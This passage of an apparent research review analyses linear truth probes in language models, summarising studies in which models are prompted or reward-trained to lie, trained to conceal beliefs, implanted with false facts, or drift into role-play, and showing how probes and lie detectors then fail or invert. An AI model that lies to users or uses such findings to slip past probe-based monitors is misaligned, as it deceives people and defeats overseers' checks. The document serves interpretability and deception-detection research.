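| Accuracy of refitted probes | The same with and without a question | Higher with a question, especially if truth must be worked out | The same |
| AUROC of a frozen bare-statement probe | Falls as the rotation grows | Survives only if some truth signal was there already | The same |
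| Average score across true and false statements | No particular change expected | May change if the model leans towards "yes" or "no" | Moves by a fixed amount |
| Correction learned from city facts and applied to sums | A rotation works for both | No single rotation works | Subtracting the same vector works for both |

Poulis and colleagues' results best fit a mixture in which simple facts leave a readable signal that remains when the prompt asks a question, and the question adds something common to several subjects. Their averages across statements can't show whether this addition is a judgement. To find out, it would help to know which individual statements change. If a model misclassified "13 + 71 = 84" as a bare statement but classified it correctly when asked a question, and its answer changed to match, it would be hard to attribute the change to a rotation or a constant shift.

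### Function vectors as a candidate task set

Independent evidence supports the idea that a prompt leaves a trace of its task inside the model. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of a task, which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the input neither explains nor demonstrates it.

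The method starts with a prompt that shows the task by example, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:". The researchers average each attention head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show a consistent task, and replace one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. The head's score is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer:

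effect = p(correct, with replacement) − p(correct, without replacement)

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, the effect would be 0.15. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

A related method looks for task vectors directly in the residual stream. Its central hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, is that a model first computes a representation of the task from the examples and then applies it to the new case. This representation is close to what psychologists call a task set.

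Truth probes usually involve instructions rather than examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. To find the relevant heads, they compared real instructions with text that was about equally probable but contained no information about the task. Across 50 tasks, adding the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, only 4 of the 20 most important heads were the same for instructions and examples in Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B.

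The small overlap is a reason not to treat evaluative stance as a single state. Asking "Is the following correct?" and showing a series of statements labelled true or false may both get a model to judge truth, but through largely different components. Poulis and colleagues' templates were all instructions, so the agreement between them doesn't show that labelled examples would produce the same direction.

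Function vectors could also provide a stronger test of the explanations than comparing probes. A researcher could extract a vector for judging truth, add it to bare statements, and check whether their activations become similar to those of questioned statements. If arithmetic probes then transferred to facts, the task state would be a cause of the shared signal. The same vector would be added to every statement, but later layers could respond to it differently for true and false ones, so the effect could be more than a constant shift. A vector for an unrelated yes-or-no task would be a useful control, because Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about a task's possible outputs. A vector for judging truth might therefore work simply by preparing the model to say "yes" or "no".

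### Asking for a judgement on purpose

Prompting a model to judge a statement may help detect falsehoods. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations that end with an assistant asserting the statement. Probes trained on the plain statements worked well on these conversations in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. But when small talk followed the assistant's claim, their accuracy was very poor, and training on one of the short conversations didn't fix this.

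They then ended every conversation with the same phrase, an instruction to consider the truths and lies in it. With this phrase added, accuracy improved greatly when they trained on short conversations and tested on long ones, but fell slightly when they trained and tested on certain different short formats. A control instruction to count letters also helped, though consistently less. The gain thus seems to come partly from giving every conversation the same ending and partly from the request to consider truth, much as in Poulis and colleagues' controls.

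Poulis and colleagues put their questions before the statement, where they can affect how the model reads it. A phrase placed after the statement cannot change the activations at any earlier token, so at most it makes the model retrieve a judgement it has already made or form one from the words still available to it. Applying the probe at the end of the statement, before the small talk begins, would help distinguish these cases, because if truth is readable there, the model registered it before the closing phrase.

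Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation separately for each format and topic, which isolates the direction but removes any shift the phrase causes. A monitor applied to a single conversation has no such average, so it would need another way to set its cut-off.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, went further and trained their probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" Some of their training prompts told the model to confess after lying, and others told it to deny the lie. The model therefore answers "No" after both honest answers and lies it denies, so a probe that only recognised the word would miss half the kinds of lie in its training data.

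Cooney and colleagues also trained versions on two other questions, which asked whether the model had been honest or whether its answer had been truthful. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly clears:

| Model | "Did you lie?" | "Were you being honest?" | "Was the answer truthful?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
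| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Median across all models tested | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The medians are close, but the wording made a large difference in some models, and no question was best in all of them. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probe for each question, so the results show that several wordings can produce a useful signal, but not whether it is the same signal. The questions also differ in meaning, since a model can give an untruthful answer by mistake without lying. The researchers tried to exclude such mistakes by keeping only cases where the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt.

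Asking for a judgement did not clearly help detect lies that models told because of a prompt. An earlier probe that asks no follow-up question had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across models. The follow-up probe did better when researchers prompted a model to hide that it knew the user's gender, scoring 0.85 against the earlier probe's 0.50. The two probes also differ in their training data, so the question may not fully explain the difference.

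Cooney and colleagues then trained models to conceal behaviours or beliefs, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the beliefs they denied. On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe and from 0.85 to 0.52 for the earlier probe. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so the follow-up probe was no better at ranking lies above honest answers. Its higher balanced accuracy came from where its cut-off happened to fall.

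A model's judgement of its own conduct can also be wrong. Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B produced confessions to four behaviours it had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A probe on the answer could accurately detect such a judgement and still be wrong about the model's behaviour.

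## How premises and conversations move the probe

A probe that reads beliefs should change its score for a statement when the prompt adds relevant evidence, but not when it adds irrelevant text. For example, someone who hears that four children are playing in some water should think it more likely that the children are wet. If a probe's score for "The children are wet" rises after the same description, the probe may be reading a sensible judgement conditional on that description.

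### Scoring a statement with and without its premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to context in this way. They paired each premise with a hypothesis that either follows from it or conflicts with it. Some pairs describe a picture the model cannot see. Others come from school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a possible answer as the hypothesis, so the model may already know whether the answer is right.

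Each prompt calls the premise "correct" and then presents the hypothesis H in two copies, one calling it "correct" and the other "incorrect". The probe scores the activation at that last word, and the two scores combine into one:

p(H) = ½ (1 + p("H is correct") − p("H is incorrect"))

For instance, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75. Every prompt contains a verdict, so the experiment shows how premises affect a judgement but includes no bare statements for comparison.

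The premise effect is the difference that a premise Q makes when the prompt calls it correct:

PE = p(H after Q) − p(H)

It should be positive when H follows from Q and negative when the two conflict. Four error scores express unwanted changes as multiples of PE. E1 uses random letters as the premise and E2 uses an unrelated premise, neither of which should make a difference. E3 and E4 test what happens when the prompt calls the premise incorrect. E3 measures how much the denied premise still supports H, which should be zero if the model accepts that label. E4 measures how much the label matters, which should be zero if the model relies on its own view of the premise. These two ideals conflict, so no probe can score zero on both.

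Here is an invented example for the hypothesis "The children are wet":

| Text before the hypothesis | p(H) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| Relevant description, called correct | 0.80 | PE = 0.30 |
| Random letters, called correct | 0.65 | E1 = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Unrelated description, called correct | 0.74 | E2 = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 |
| Relevant description, called incorrect | 0.60 | E3 = 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33; E4 = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

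If the denied description had left p(H) at 0.50 or lowered it, E3 would be zero. If it had raised p(H) to 0.80, E4 would be zero.

Premises affected even probes trained without them. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic probe trained this way gave an average score of 0.78 to science answers that followed from the premises and 0.24 to answers that conflicted with them. Some of that gap would exist without premises, because the answers that follow from them are also correct. But when the prompt presented the same premises as incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. The answers had not changed, so the gap must have narrowed because of how the prompt presented the premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe beat chance and was also unaffected by the premises. Choosing a different layer therefore wouldn't isolate a context-independent belief.

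### When irrelevant text moves the score

The probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. These are the errors for logistic probes in Llama 2 7B, each at its most accurate layer:

| Error | Science, trained without premises | Science, trained with premises | Pictures, trained without premises | Pictures, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, random letters | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
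| E2, unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| E3, denied premise still supports H | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| E4, calling the premise incorrect matters | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.28 |

For probes trained without premises, random letters and unrelated premises moved the scores about as much as relevant premises did. Training with premises roughly halved E1 and reduced E2, but both remained large. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce errors, which were sometimes higher for Llama 2 13B.

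These scores probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose relevant premises move two hypotheses by 0.30 and 0.05, while random letters move each by 0.10. The ratios of the random effect to the relevant one are 0.33 and 2, which average 1.17, even though the relevant premises had the larger average effect. Schouten and colleagues left out the most extreme values, which reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. The errors also ignore direction, so the effects of random letters count in full even when they raise some scores and lower others.

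Irrelevant text can also indicate how reliable its source is. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so one falsehood is a reason to expect another. They had Llama 3 8B complete simple claims about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable than after two true ones. This could explain why a single statement's truth score depends on the reliability of the text around it. It explains E1 and E2 less well, because greater trust in the text should raise the scores for both "H is correct" and "H is incorrect", and the combined score subtracts one from the other.

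Results for longer passages are more mixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far a passage turns the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. At the last layer, relevant passages usually turned the direction further than random text did in the two larger models, but often did not in the two smaller ones. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with that knowledge. However, the researchers read the activations just before the model supported or refuted a statement as instructed, so the direction may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give.

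Another approach is to put the premise and the conclusion in one sentence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models. They paired each statement P that the probe classed as true with other statements x that it had not classed as false, then calculated the share of pairings in which P's score stayed above a threshold. The typical share was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. One might expect a share close to 1 for cities, because most city statements have no bearing on one another.

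Part of the shortfall arises because the measure uses the probability that the whole conditional is true, without dividing by the probability of x. If P and x are unrelated and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the measure gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whereas the ordinary conditional probability of P is still 0.9. P could therefore fall below the threshold even though x is no evidence against it. With a second estimator that makes such a correction, the shares were close to 1. Dies and colleagues therefore put more weight on the relative stability of beliefs than on the absolute values.

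### Whose view of the premise counts

For probes trained with premises, labeling a premise incorrect mattered a great deal for the science questions and much less for the pictures, where a denied description kept about four-fifths of its effect. This is the reverse of what one would expect if the model relied on its own beliefs. The model may have learned the science facts, so it would have some reason to ignore a prompt that calls them incorrect. Its only information about the pictures comes from the prompt, so it should rely on the prompt there.

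The probe may be detecting how well the hypothesis matches the description, regardless of whether the prompt calls the description correct. That would resemble the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggested for negated sentences. But some of the effect may be reasonable, because an incorrect description can be nearly right. If a description says four children are in the water and the picture shows three, it is still true that the children are wet.

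Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also seems to affect how much premises move the probe. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with its instruction-tuned version on the science questions. In the later layers, the tuned version's probe scores depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Alternatively, tuning could just make the model better at processing the word "incorrect".

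They then tested whether the model uses its representation of the premise. In Llama 2 13B, they took premises that the prompt called correct, pushed their activations along the truth direction towards falsehood, and used the same direction to measure the probability of the hypothesis. This probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for those that conflicted with it. The truth direction therefore affects how the model judges later statements, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires. But they changed the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so the intervention may have made the label look more like "incorrect" instead of changing a belief about the premise.

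### False facts in the prompt

A premise can also contradict something the model already knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they put the claim in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. In another, they trained the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported the claim.

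After either prompting or training on documents, a standard truth probe usually classified the false claim as true and the corresponding fact as false, except when the claim was especially absurd. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, whereas the model trained on documents usually defended it. The probe therefore barely distinguished an assumption that the model would often drop when challenged from something closer to a stored belief.

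The researchers trained a different probe on Llama 3.1 8B specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from the truth, and it identified most of them. They caution that this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because implanted claims may differ from ordinary facts in other ways.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a more direct sign of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they would favour in the output, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the ordinary Qwen3 8B, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. A version trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied did not show this increase. The ordinary model was given answers written by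 the trained version, so some of the signal could have come from text it would not have produced itself, but the results were similar when the researchers measured only the prompt.

Together, these experiments suggest that a model can represent a claim as true for the purposes of a prompt while also representing it as actually false. The experiments used different models, prompts and measurements, so it isn't certain that both happen at once.

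### Opposite day

A conversation can also invert a probe's output without offering any evidence about the statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this with Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" correct for half of them. They paired each question with each answer in turn, as though the model had given it, and trained a logistic probe on the activations at "Yes" and "No".

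They summarised the probe's scores with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(other answer)]

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the vacuum question, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation raised both scores by 4, the question would still add 5, so an equal shift in both scores does not affect the margin. The margin becomes negative only if, on balance, the probe scores the wrong answers higher.

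In the opposite-day conversation, the user asks the model to give the opposite of the real answer to everything. Scripted replies then give two examples, one of which places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The instruction alone greatly reduced the margin on new science questions, and the examples made it negative. A probe for ethical answers also inverted.

Opposite day is no reason to think that sound travels through a vacuum, so this inversion is not a reasonable conditional judgement. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which answer is appropriate, which is ordinarily also the factual answer but was not in this conversation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that truth can remain linearly recoverable when a probe fails, so the inversion need not mean that the model had lost the facts. Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions from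 both ordinary and opposite-day prompts and found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in both.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The retrained probe still inverted in two other conversations, one where a model discusses whether it is conscious and one where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as though Gemma had produced the replies, although neither came from Gemma. The margins for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, while those for generic facts stayed roughly the same. The results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

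The model's own answers changed in much the same way. These are their accuracies, not the probe's:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

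So training the probe to withstand one instruction to answer falsely did not ensure that it could separate facts from the answers that other conversations encourage. The chakras result is clearer than the one about conscious experiences, because it is debatable whether "No" is the factual answer when a model is asked if it has them. The fall in accuracy on identity questions after the chakras conversation also makes sense, since a model that has called itself a god may well answer differently when asked if it is a language model.

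Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts. They also read activations only after the answer appeared, so they could not easily test whether those activations affected what the model said. Asking a question may have changed the model's role or representations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe's scores for bare statements about chakras would have inverted too.

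### Judgement, role or error

Two explanations fit the contrast between topic questions and generic facts. The model may take what it has already said as true, in which case the chakras conversation is evidence about chakras but not about sound in a vacuum. Or it may be playing a spiritual guide, which would also change its answers about chakras but not necessarily its answers about physics.

A scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, helps to separate these explanations. The margin on questions about consciousness shifted back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Both sides' claims remained in the conversation, so a judgement based on all of them should not have shifted in this way. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-playing rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. That seems the best explanation,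 although a model that gave most weight to the latest message could produce the same pattern.

Stories moved the margin much less than conversations did. When the model's earlier reply was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more. This fits the role-playing explanation, because someone who writes a story about a conscious machine has not claimed to be one. It also fits conditional judgement, because a sensible reader does not treat fiction as evidence.

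The effect of model size is also ambiguous. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker inversions, and the 4-billion-parameter model's scores changed little. Larger models may take on roles more readily, or the smallest model may have been worse at following the conversations. In either case, the smallest model's steadier scores are not good evidence that its beliefs were more stable.

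It is easier to identify probe error when a score changes but the model's answers stay accurate. In one test, the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its own replies about chakras. The topic margin partly recovered, but the margin for generic facts fell, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Probes trained with the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues failed more clearly. After the long conversations, they often did worse than chance on generic facts, although the model still answered questions about those facts well.

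When researchers try to correct a model by pushing it along a fixed direction, the effect of the push can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when no conversation came before them. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the push worked much as it had with no prior conversation, so testing a direction in one long conversation doesn't guarantee how it will behave in another. These directions came from the token before the answer, so they don't directly explain the inverted margins.

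## When instructions prescribe a false answer

On opposite day, the answer the user wanted was the false one. Such an instruction separates two things that normally coincide: whether a statement is true, and the prescribed answer, which is the answer that the instructions call for whether or not it is true. Suppose a model must reply "true" or "false" to each statement under one of two instructions:

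| Instruction | Statement | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | Paris is in France | True | "True" |
| Answer correctly | Paris is in Egypt | False | "False" |
| Answer incorrectly | Paris is in France | True | "False" |
| Answer incorrectly | Paris is in Egypt | False | "True" |

When the instruction is to answer correctly, the prescribed answer always matches the truth. The labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are then the same, so training on either set produces the same probe. Testing it on more prompts of this kind can't show which of the two it reads. Prompts that call for incorrect answers can, because a truth probe should score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Egypt", and a probe for the prescribed answer should do the reverse.

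### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Suppose the researcher applies this probe unchanged to prompts that call for incorrect answers. Let T be its score for a random true statement and F its score for a random false one. Its AUROC as a truth probe is

A(truth) = P(T > F) + ½ P(T = F)

Under this instruction, the prescribed answer is "true" for exactly the false statements. To measure how well the same scores detect the prescribed answer, we therefore swap the two classes:

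A(prescribed) = P(F > T) + ½ P(T = F)

One score must be higher or the two must tie, so the probabilities add up to one:

A(truth) + A(prescribed) = P(T > F) + P(F > T) + P(T = F) = 1

Suppose two true statements score 1 and 3, and two false ones score 2 and 4. The true statement scores higher in only one of the four true-false pairs (3 against 2), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

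This holds for any scores, even random ones, so it isn't evidence about the model. But it matters for interpreting a truth probe that has an AUROC of 0.05 on a model that is lying. The same scores detect the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.95, and a result that far from chance shows that the probe carries information about the truth. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

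### A game with allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu studied this ambiguity with a game. The system prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The letters change at random on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter is coming.

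Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every trial tested and almost always told allies the truth. Jayabahu then trained two kinds of probe to predict the secret value from the activations just before the answer, one on ally trials only and the other on both ally and rival trials. On new rival trials, at the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three separately trained models, while the probe trained on both scored 1.000 in all three. The secret value was therefore still readable from the activations while the model lied about it, but the ally-trained probe detected the prescribed answer instead, with an AUROC of 0.994.

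One might suspect that the successful probe is just the other one with its sign reversed. But reversal would give a cosine similarity of −1, and the actual figure was 0.53. (Jayabahu did not keep the successful probe's AUROC on new ally trials, so the results don't confirm that it works for both kinds of user.)

The ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and began to fail at around layer 24 to 26 of 42. So a probe can read different things at different layers, even when it is trained on the same labels at each one.

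Probes trained on truthful contexts don't always invert, either. Under the same rewards, a Llama 3.1 8B model and a Mistral 7B model learned to always give rivals the same value, regardless of the truth. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth, so they evidently weren't reading the prescribed answer. Perhaps the probes that inverted were reading the answer the model was about to give, which matches the prescribed answer only when the model follows the rules. A comparison on trials where the model breaks the rules could settle this, but Jayabahu doesn't report one.

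Differences in how consistently models follow the rules can also look like differences between kinds of deception. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 when rewards had taught the model to lie and at least 0.985 when a prompt told it to. But the prompted model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time. In eight comparisons where the reward-trained and prompted models both followed the rules perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 for both.

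### What the successful probe recovers

The perfect score is not evidence of a stored belief, because the prompt states the secret value and the probe may be reading a copy that the model carries forward. The value was already fully readable by layer 4. A model might have learned in training that Paris is in France, but it can't have learned whether this particular flag is set to 1.

The comparison was also uneven, because the successful probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally-trained one on about 350, and only the successful probe's training data included rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which are not available for a model that has never been caught lying.

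In a harder version, the model had to work out the value. In one possible prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the value is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it wasn't copying a value from the prompt. But this model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Its ally-trained probe stayed between 0.374 and 0.551, so the contrast found in the main experiment did not recur. The prompt also still contained all the information needed to work out the value.

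Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires that the model use the direction a probe finds, and there is also little sign that it uses this one. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Jayabahu also tested a Gemma model prompted to lie, on rival trials where the secret value was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with pushes along the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the same pushes along the better probe's direction. Every trial received the same push, so these effects could come from a bias towards answering 1. Still, the direction from the probe that reads the secret value better had less influence on the answer.

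### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Jayabahu also varied the instruction to lie, using Llama 3.1 8B and a simpler game without letter codes. The 15 versions ranged from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value is wise to a demand to lie to every rival without exception. Jayabahu trained a new probe on each version's ally trials, and the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained on one reference version and applied to the other 14 without retraining scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

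The two probes differed most under the strictest instruction. Both classified all of the new ally trials correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted probe's results might conclude that the strict wording had inverted the model's representation of truth.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Let t be +1 if the secret value is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for the truth and one for the prescribed answer, and let k be the relative strength of the second:

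- ally trials: (t, kt)
- rival trials: (t, −kt)

A difference-of-means probe trained on ally trials has direction (2, 2k). On rival trials, its score is

2t − 2k²t = 2(1 − k²)t

The refitted probe ranks rival trials perfectly when k is below 1 and exactly backwards when k is above 1. Suppose k is 0.5 under the reference instruction and 1.1 under the strict one. On the strict instruction's rival trials, the refitted probe's score is −0.42t, so its AUROC is 0. The frozen probe has direction (2, 1), so its score is 2t − 1.1t = 0.9t and its AUROC is 1. Both probes are perfect on ally trials. The truth signal is the same under both instructions, but under the strict one the prescribed answer is slightly more prominent than the truth.

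In the real experiment, the activations changed too. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 versions moved the activations further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it, though. When Jayabahu took probes from the game with a stated value and applied them frozen to the game where the model must work out the value, AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 on the second game, so the information was available but the frozen probes didn't detect it.

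### Whether the factual signal survives

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested instructions to lie about facts that models may have learned in training. Their truthful prompt describes an honest assistant and asks it to assess a statement correctly. The deceptive prompt describes a dishonest assistant and asks it to assess the statement incorrectly. The neutral prompt asks for an assessment without mentioning honesty. These are the models' accuracies on simple affirmative statements, measured against the truth:

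| Model | Truthful | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 98% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 96% | 92% |

A model that followed the deceptive prompt perfectly would score 0%. Long and colleagues studied the activations of the two models that came closest, but even these were less consistent on negated statements, scoring 32% and 44%.

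Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the instructed answer from the activations just before the model replied. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, one type of probe averaged 83% accuracy with the truthful prompt, 86% with the neutral one and 79% with the deceptive one. They conclude that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, so the model's "factual signal is preserved". They suggest that the model lies by changing its choice of word in later layers.

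Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, so they didn't show that one boundary separates true from false statements under all three. Under the deceptive prompt, they trained the probe to predict the false answer. Reversing its output would turn it into a truth probe with the same accuracy, so true and false statements do remain distinguishable. But a model has to register which statements are true in order to answer them all incorrectly. The probe could be reading the planned answer, with no separate factual signal left at that point.

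A better test would train a probe with the truthful prompt, freeze it, and apply it to the deceptive one to see whether its ranking of true and false statements stays the same or reverses. Long and colleagues don't report this comparison.

They do have evidence that the deceptive prompt changes the model's internal state. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features were similar under the truthful and neutral prompts but differed sharply under the deceptive one, particularly between layers 10 and 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. But these averages combine true and false statements, so they show that the instruction had an effect, not that it changed how the model represents truth.

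Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads under either an honest or a lying system prompt, then tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, some probes remained around 90% accurate. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy fell as low as 10% for many probes, and the directions learned under the two prompts became nearly opposite.

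Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. To test which layers matter, they copied attention-head outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Copying them in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads in those layers raised it to 83% on the full set of scientific facts. These layers therefore help determine whether the model lies. This supports the explanation, but the copied outputs may carry the honest instruction as well as information about the statement.

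The change with depth resembles what happened to the ally-trained probes. According to Jayabahu, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to answer falsely in certain contexts. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Together, these results suggest that a truth signal often survives in the middle layers when a model is instructed to lie, but that late-layer probes are more likely to read the model's answer.

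The pattern isn't universal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) placed true and false statements after Zou and colleagues' instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement violates this instruction, so they labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. At layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 against these labels, or about 0.45 against labels for truth. The probes stopped tracking truth but didn't clearly switch to favouring false statements, as the instruction prescribed. The example above would give this result, with some added noise, if k were close to 1.

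A single probe trained on ordinary facts, the dishonest-person statements and several other datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. But to match their labels, the probe must usually rank true statements above false ones with ordinary prompts and below them after the dishonest instruction. So it can't be detecting truth alone, and may be detecting whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for.

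### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

Some probes are trained directly on the difference between honest and dishonest instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built theirs from Zou and colleagues' honesty format. They inserted the same statement as the model's reply after a system prompt instructing honesty and after one instructing dishonesty. They left out the reply's last five tokens to limit what the probe learned from whether the statement was true.

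They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens, and tested them all on the same responses. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. For example, if two probes trained with one pair of prompts scored 0.4 and 0.5, and two trained with another pair scored 0.8 and 0.9, the squared differences from the overall average would add up to 0.17. The difference between the two pairs' averages would account for 0.16 of that, so the choice of prompts would explain 94% of the variation.

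In the experiment, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. For example, they tried only three layers for Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the network.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a reply. The small effect of the statements doesn't show this, because each statement appears in both classes and its content largely cancels out. The prompts would also have a large effect if the probes simply recognised the instructions.

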